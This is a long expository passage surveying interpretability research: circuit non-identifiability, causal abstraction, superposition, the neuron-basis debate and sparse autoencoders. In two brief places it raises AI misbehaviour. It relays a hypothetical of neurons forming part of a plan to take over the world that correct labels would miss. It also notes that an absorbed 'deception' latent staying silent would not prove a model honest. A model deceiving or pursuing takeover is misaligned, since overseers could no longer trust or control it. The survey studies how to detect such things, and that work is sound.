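In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests determine a mechanistic explanation uniquely. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, for example "A or B, and not both". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could list every circuit in it.

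In one study, researchers found 85 circuits in a network, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron in a circuit so that the gates matched the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from an algorithm and searched the network for its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted. In total, they found 159 ways to map the two onto the network, all with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

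Requiring perfect circuit accuracy, gates that match the activations, or perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did not single out one explanation, and neither did preferring the sparsest circuit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that researchers should reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more node.

The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

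These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In another of the XOR networks, one explanation says a neuron computes the OR of two earlier neurons, and another says it copies the first of those two. The explanations predict different outputs only when the first earlier neuron is 0 and the second is 1. No input can produce this combination, because the first is 0 only when both network inputs are 1, and the second is then 0 as well. A researcher could produce it by patching in values for the two neurons from different runs, which might show that one explanation is wrong.

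XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four inputs, so the IIA of a variable depends on 16 pairs of inputs. A task with more inputs would probably eliminate many of the explanations. Still, the increase with network size gives no reason to expect a unique explanation in a large model. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

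DAS considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between network and algorithm can be any invertible function within each layer, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
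- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify the input from the activations, as a lookup table would. The third lets it convert the result of each swap into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third sometimes fail.

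The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could learn it from data. The team therefore trained invertible neural networks as maps and tested them on the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate value, the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, while in the ABAB order it is the second.

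The learned maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, with random weights. The theorem does not cover these models, since they cannot do the task. They also contain no learned mechanism for finding the indirect object, so the map must have supplied it. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

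On a second task, a small network had to decide whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. Rotations found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but had much lower IIA in the third layer, which would suggest that the third layer no longer stores them in an accessible form. This drop disappeared with non-linear maps, but those maps also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained version of the network, so they can fit far too much in practice. They did not fit every algorithm, since one stayed near 50% with every type of map, but Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

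### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching along a single direction can also mislead, because it can work by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons that outputs its input x. Their activations are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Neuron h₃ copies the input to the output. Neuron h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

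Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching h₃ changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, gives the same output. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second patch uses a difference between the runs in h₁ to change the output through h₂.

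Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. An MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Using DAS on the indirect-object task, they found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to represent the position of the names, although this layer contributes very little to the known circuit. They think the same effect could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. They do not reject patching along directions in general, and for the same position information they also found a direction that passed further tests of whether the model uses it.

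Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They objected that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues compare patching along a direction with patching along only the component of it that can affect the output. For h₃, this component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ itself would count as an illusion.

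This objection depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales such vectors to length one, and they expected this to strengthen their case. But patching along the rescaled vector gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The combination of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, and both fail without rescaling, so the test cannot separate the two directions in this small network.

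Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much patching reduced the logit difference between the two names. Their directions in MLP layers scored between 0% and 4.2% on IIA, while the model itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. If they are right, the GPT-2 example provides little evidence about interventions with a high IIA.

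The toy network still shows that a patch can succeed perfectly without revealing the mechanism in use. Craver's two-way test gives a clearer answer, because only h₃ both changes with the input and affects the output. The input changes h₁, which has no effect on the output, while h₂ affects the output but doesn't change with the input. But this answer depends on single neurons being the right units. Wu and colleagues point out that x can also be written as x − x + x, so one could describe the same network as copying its input in two different ways.

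### Three replies

Restricting the map is the most direct answer to the non-linear result, and Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe features are directions. But a linear map will miss features that the network represents non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that some exist. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy and never settled it.

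Restricting the maps would not solve the other problems, because the misleading direction in the toy network is linear and the XOR explanations assign variables to sets of neurons without any rotation. Another option is to restrict the interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to set variables only to values that the model itself produces. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues already assumes such a restriction, so it would still apply.

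Testing explanations on new inputs looks more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low, even though their maps had worked on new examples of the kind they were trained on. New inputs can also separate properties that always occur together in the original dataset, which causal scrubbing cannot do. XOR has no further inputs to test, so a researcher would need new interventions instead. These can also mislead, as they did in the dispute over group multiplication.

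Researchers could also accept that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions. Pîslar and colleagues use several explanations in a more limited way. They assign different inputs to different algorithms, so the explanations do not conflict, and they can leave some inputs unexplained to get higher IIA on the rest.

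Whether conflicting explanations are acceptable depends on what they are used for. Patching either h₃ or the combination of h₁ and h₂ can change the toy network's output from 1 to 5. But to make the network smaller, someone can delete both h₁ and h₂ without changing any output, while deleting h₃ makes every output zero.

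## What single neurons respond to, and the superposition hypothesis

Craver's test singled out h₃ in the toy network with three hidden neurons, but only if we assume that single neurons are the right units. In a trained model, this assumption makes sense if each neuron has a role that someone can state. Researchers look for these roles mainly by finding out what makes each neuron fire.

### How to study one neuron

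To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start by running the network on a large dataset and looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most. If the top hundred photographs all show dogs, the neuron may be a dog detector. In an image network, researchers can also synthesise an image that excites the neuron. They start from random pixels and repeatedly use the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel to make small changes that raise the activation. Photographs of dogs often contain grass and leads too, and a synthesised image can show which of these the neuron responds to. Researchers can then check their interpretation against the weights, as they did for the curve detectors, because the weights show which earlier neurons excite or inhibit this one.

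Text consists of discrete tokens, so researchers cannot adjust it gradually as they can pixels. For language models, they rely more on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Since 2023, they have often had another language model read these examples and describe what the neuron responds to. A model then predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations.

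Top examples can mislead because they show only a neuron's strongest activations. The dog neuron might also fire at half strength for thousands of pictures of bread, none of which would be among the top hundred. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, dealt with this by classifying photographs at many activation strengths. The weak activations came from edges and angles, which a curve-detecting algorithm would be expected to pick up, so any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

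The choice of dataset matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, a Google language model. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but those from another could suggest a different pattern for the same neuron. Any one dataset contains only a small part of the language, so its top sentences may just be the closest it has to whatever the neuron detects.

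### Neurons with several apparent meanings

Even with careful sampling, many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a shared property that nobody has noticed. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explanatory post, suggests testing the neuron on other things that have a proposed shared property. If it detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The post reports that researchers had run such experiments on neurons like this one and found that they responded only to cats and cars. But these experiments can rule out only the shared properties that someone thinks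 to test.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is only one hypothesis about its cause. A comment on the post suggests another cause with the hypothetical example of a neuron that tracks entropy. People without that concept would see the neuron respond both to heat and to two gases mixing, and would conclude that it was polysemantic.

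### The theory of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, asked when a network benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. The input is a list x of n features. Each is usually zero, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

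x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The model exactly recovers the inputs (0.8, 0), where h = 0.8, and (0, 0.5), where h = −0.5. But (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), which is wrong by 0.5 on both features. This error is called interference, and here it occurs only when both features are active.

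The alternative is to use the whole dimension for the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The average squared error is p²/3 if they share the dimension and p/3 − p²/4 if they do not. When both are always active, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.08 without sharing. When each is active 10% of the time, sharing is about nine times better, with an error of 0.003 compared with 0.031. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, so under these assumptions sharing gives a lower error even for features active half the time.

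Sharing relies on the ReLU. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce −0.8 for the second feature. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a version with no ReLU, it kept the m most important features and dropped the others.

They also trained networks with five features and two dimensions. If the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. If each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

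Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If all five have length one, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's output and −0.81 to each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative constant in b can remove the 0.31. But this constant also lowers the feature's own output, so the directions have to be longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and a constant of −0.45, a feature with value 1 comes out as 1, but one with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

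In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate groups with regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

If we treat h in the two-feature network as a neuron, it responds to two unrelated things. If large models work like this, listing what each neuron responds to will not identify their features, and researchers need another method, such as sparse autoencoders. The toy experiments show that superposition is a good solution when a network needs to represent more rare features than it has dimensions. They cannot show that trained language models are in this situation, because the researchers chose the features themselves.

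### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and much of the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples contradict the earlier report that such neurons respond only to cats and cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge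 Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If this was superposition, later neurons should recover the car feature from those neurons' combined activity. Cammarata says none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

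His most informative evidence comes from training new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He found that 99% to 100% were when he used later improvements to the architecture but kept the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. In the toy model, by contrast, a shortage of dimensions makes unrelated features share them.

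Other work on the original network partly supports the older view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered and to split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. It was a very early report that gave examples but no systematic comparison.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one concept starts to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final set of inputs looks arbitrary unless you know the intermediate step. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and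 some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

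Thezvi points out that the two figures are not comparable. GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model. Better tools probably explain part of this increase, but part may come from a different standard for what counts as one meaning.

Counting poles separately also makes the result weaker evidence against the theory. A neuron that worked like h in the two-feature example would count as two poles with one function each, even though it held two unrelated features. The 90% figure is therefore evidence against several unrelated features sharing a pole, but not against opposite pairs, which are among the simplest arrangements in the toy model.

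Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact percentage, because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on whether related uses count as one. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its uses seemed unrelated because a tool that looked only at earlier words missed that the next word was "boat".

### Measurements since the essay

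*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion, appeared in November. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When the team ablated the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

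Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This is a better test than asking whether the texts that most activate a neuron look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. But they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

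They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether these predicted new activations. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely close to the neuron's subject, so even a rough description might pass. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. The simulated values undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

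Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons write to the residual stream. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so one that served two unrelated features might add traces of the second whenever it fired for the first. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs because it responds to text about both the Gospel writer John and John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, but it contributes "John" in both cases.

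inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, it would be a lot of work to explain how they produce a single prediction.

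inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert similar tokens in the first place. Nobody has yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends less on what the token is.

### The objections

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Striking examples cannot show how common such neurons are, or how often the same researcher would find a theme in a random mixture. The companion paper partly answers this objection with systematic tests on one model.

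Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Labeling every neuron would not meet the demanding standard of understanding that ARC applied to AlgZoo, because labels do not show how neurons combine.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes a similar point about circuits, and also thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's worry with a hypothetical neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Researchers could label both neurons correctly without discovering the plan.

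The residual stream would still have superposition even if every neuron in a typical MLP layer represented a single feature of its own. Such a layer has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so if each neuron wrote a different feature, the features' directions would have to overlap. Researchers who work with directions in the stream would still have to separate those features.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

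The two theories differ on which meanings end up in the same neuron. Interference does no harm if two features never occur together, so superposition predicts that a neuron's meanings will often be unrelated and rarely appear in the same text. Recursive generalisation predicts that they will be related, and that the later ones will develop from the earlier ones during training. To test this, researchers could save copies of a language model throughout training and record when each meaning appears. They could also train the same model at different widths, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, and check whether the neurons of narrower models have broader meanings or more unrelated ones.

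Any such test needs a fixed standard for what counts as related. Without one, an explanation can treat every new input as an offshoot, which makes it easy to vary in the sense that Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise. One control would be to mix the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons and ask a judge to find a common theme. If the judge succeeded nearly as often as with single neurons, the 90% figure would be weak evidence about the model. For the cat-and-car neuron, researchers could compare V shapes that are neither cats nor cars with cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. If Cammarata is right, the V shapes should excite the neuron more.

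Descriptions also need testing on unusual inputs, as the BERT experiment showed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate problematic behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary web text could still miss a rare mode that matters in those situations.

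## Sparse autoencoders and whether their features are the network's own

Even if most neurons have one main role, researchers need a way to find features in the residual stream, where no single entry is special. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns a dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. Nobody specifies the features in advance, and training only rewards the SAE for describing each activation accurately with few directions. Researchers disagree about whether the network itself computes with these directions or whether they are just a convenient way to describe its activations.

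### Training a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of non-negative numbers f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions. Researchers call a dictionary entry a latent, which leaves open whether it matches a feature of the network. There are usually many more latents than entries in x. Training minimises

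‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes every active latent costly in proportion to its value. The directions have length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b_dec = 0. The encoder has the rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the constants −0.5, −0.5 and 0. For x = (3.4, 3.7) it computes −0.8, −0.2 and 5, and the ReLU replaces the negative values with zero. So f = (0, 0, 5) and x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If λ = 0.2, the penalty is 1 and the total loss is 1.25. The first two directions could reproduce x exactly, with the values 3.4 and 3.7, but the penalty,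 and therefore the total loss, would be 1.42. Training therefore favours the less accurate description, which uses a single latent.

It would also favour a value of 4.9 over 5 for that latent, because this lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each activation. A JumpReLU SAE sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

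### Labelling the latents

The directions in a trained dictionary come without labels, so researchers use a language model to write descriptions of the latents, as they do for neurons. Scoring these descriptions by simulating the activations takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that take less. In detection, a judge model reads the description and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Results are often summarized by the AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

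These scores measure only how well a label predicts when the latent is active. To test what the latent does, researchers can steer the model with the latent's dictionary direction, dᵢ. They change the latent's value from fᵢ to v, which adds (v − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation.

### The results of 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they considered the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. One feature they found responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters.

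Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method because a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the network itself could not access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities. They wanted three things from a dictionary: people can tell when each feature is active, its effects on later computation fit that interpretation, and the features together explain a significant part of what the layer does. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, but claimed to explain only "a non-trivial portion" of the MLP layer. They did not take a position on whether models are really composed of features, although finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features are more than a description of one model.

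Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from this tiny model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison, in a blog post also called *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes others that respond to sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. Many features worked across languages and also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. According to the paper's abstract, steering with the features changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their interpretation.

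This showed that the method works on a production model, but not that it finds everything the model represents. The dictionaries described one point in the network and did not show how earlier layers had computed the features. Even at that point, a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

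Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

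Many of the unshared latents still had good labels, so a single run may miss many interpretable features. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across runs. They should agree more if runs differ because the network has more features than a dictionary has room for and each run picks a different selection. Longer training raised the agreement, so part of the disagreement may come from unfinished training.

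Consistency also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with the original penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of this kind in GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents would be stable with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent was active.

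*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes the disagreement between runs look less serious. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, the unstable latents also covered much the same low-dimensional spaces in every run, but each run divided those spaces along different axes. A researcher could therefore trust a claim about one of these spaces more than a claim about any single axis in it.

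### Larger dictionaries

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size. In a larger dictionary, the base64 feature from 2023 split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary just adds detail, like a map at a larger scale. They defined canonical units as a unique and complete set whose members are atomic, meaning that they do not break down further.

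Researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the smaller dictionary's error fell, the added latent had contributed new information. If the error rose, the dictionary now represented the same information twice. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 of the smallest one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was missing this information, since its error was 3.29 on inputs where the latent was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

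Other latents in larger dictionaries combined several latents from smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution, just as it favoured the single direction (0.6, 0.8) in the numerical example, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

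Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's components, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

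The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions and, like any other SAE, was trained to find sparse descriptions, so its components are not obviously the network's basic units either. Still, they closely resembled latents from a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which supports the view that larger dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones contain.

### General latents that go silent

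Sparsity can also distort a latent in ways its label doesn't show. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", which activated a separate latent for that word instead.

The model does encode the fact that "short" starts with S. The "short" latent's direction contained a small component of the starts-with-S direction, about a fifth as large as in the main latent. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

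Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a and b are perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and a is present whenever b is, so that the activation is then a + b. Two separate latents reproduce this activation with a penalty of 2λ. One latent in the direction (a + b)/√2 reproduces it equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ, provided the general "starts with S" latent does not activate. In a toy dataset with four features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

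"A is for Absorption" reports feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. It occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. All the evidence from language models concerns first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. If the same thing happens to a latent labelled "deception", its inactivity would not show that the model is being honest.

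### Networks with random weights

A label can also correctly describe a latent even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues applied the test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word no longer had a consistent representation.

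For each SAE, they scored the labels of 100 latents by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Trained and random networks differed more clearly in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference for their one-layer transformer.

A random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If "cat" always has the same embedding, it tends to produce similar activations in later layers, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. The label "the word cat" would then score very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

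The study therefore shows that a high average score for labels is weak evidence that a dictionary reflects anything the network learned, though SAEs may still find learned features in trained networks.

### The circle of weekdays

An SAE can only add up directions, so it fits badly if a feature needs more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as needing several dimensions only if no rotation and shift can separate it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

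Engels et al. (2024) searched for features with more than one dimension by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in the right order, and so did the months. The days-of-the-week group ranked ninth of 1,000 in GPT-2 on a score for how hard a feature is to split into lower-dimensional ones.

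Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as patching the whole layer. GPT-2 also had the circle but got only 8 right, so finding a representation does not show that the model can calculate with it.

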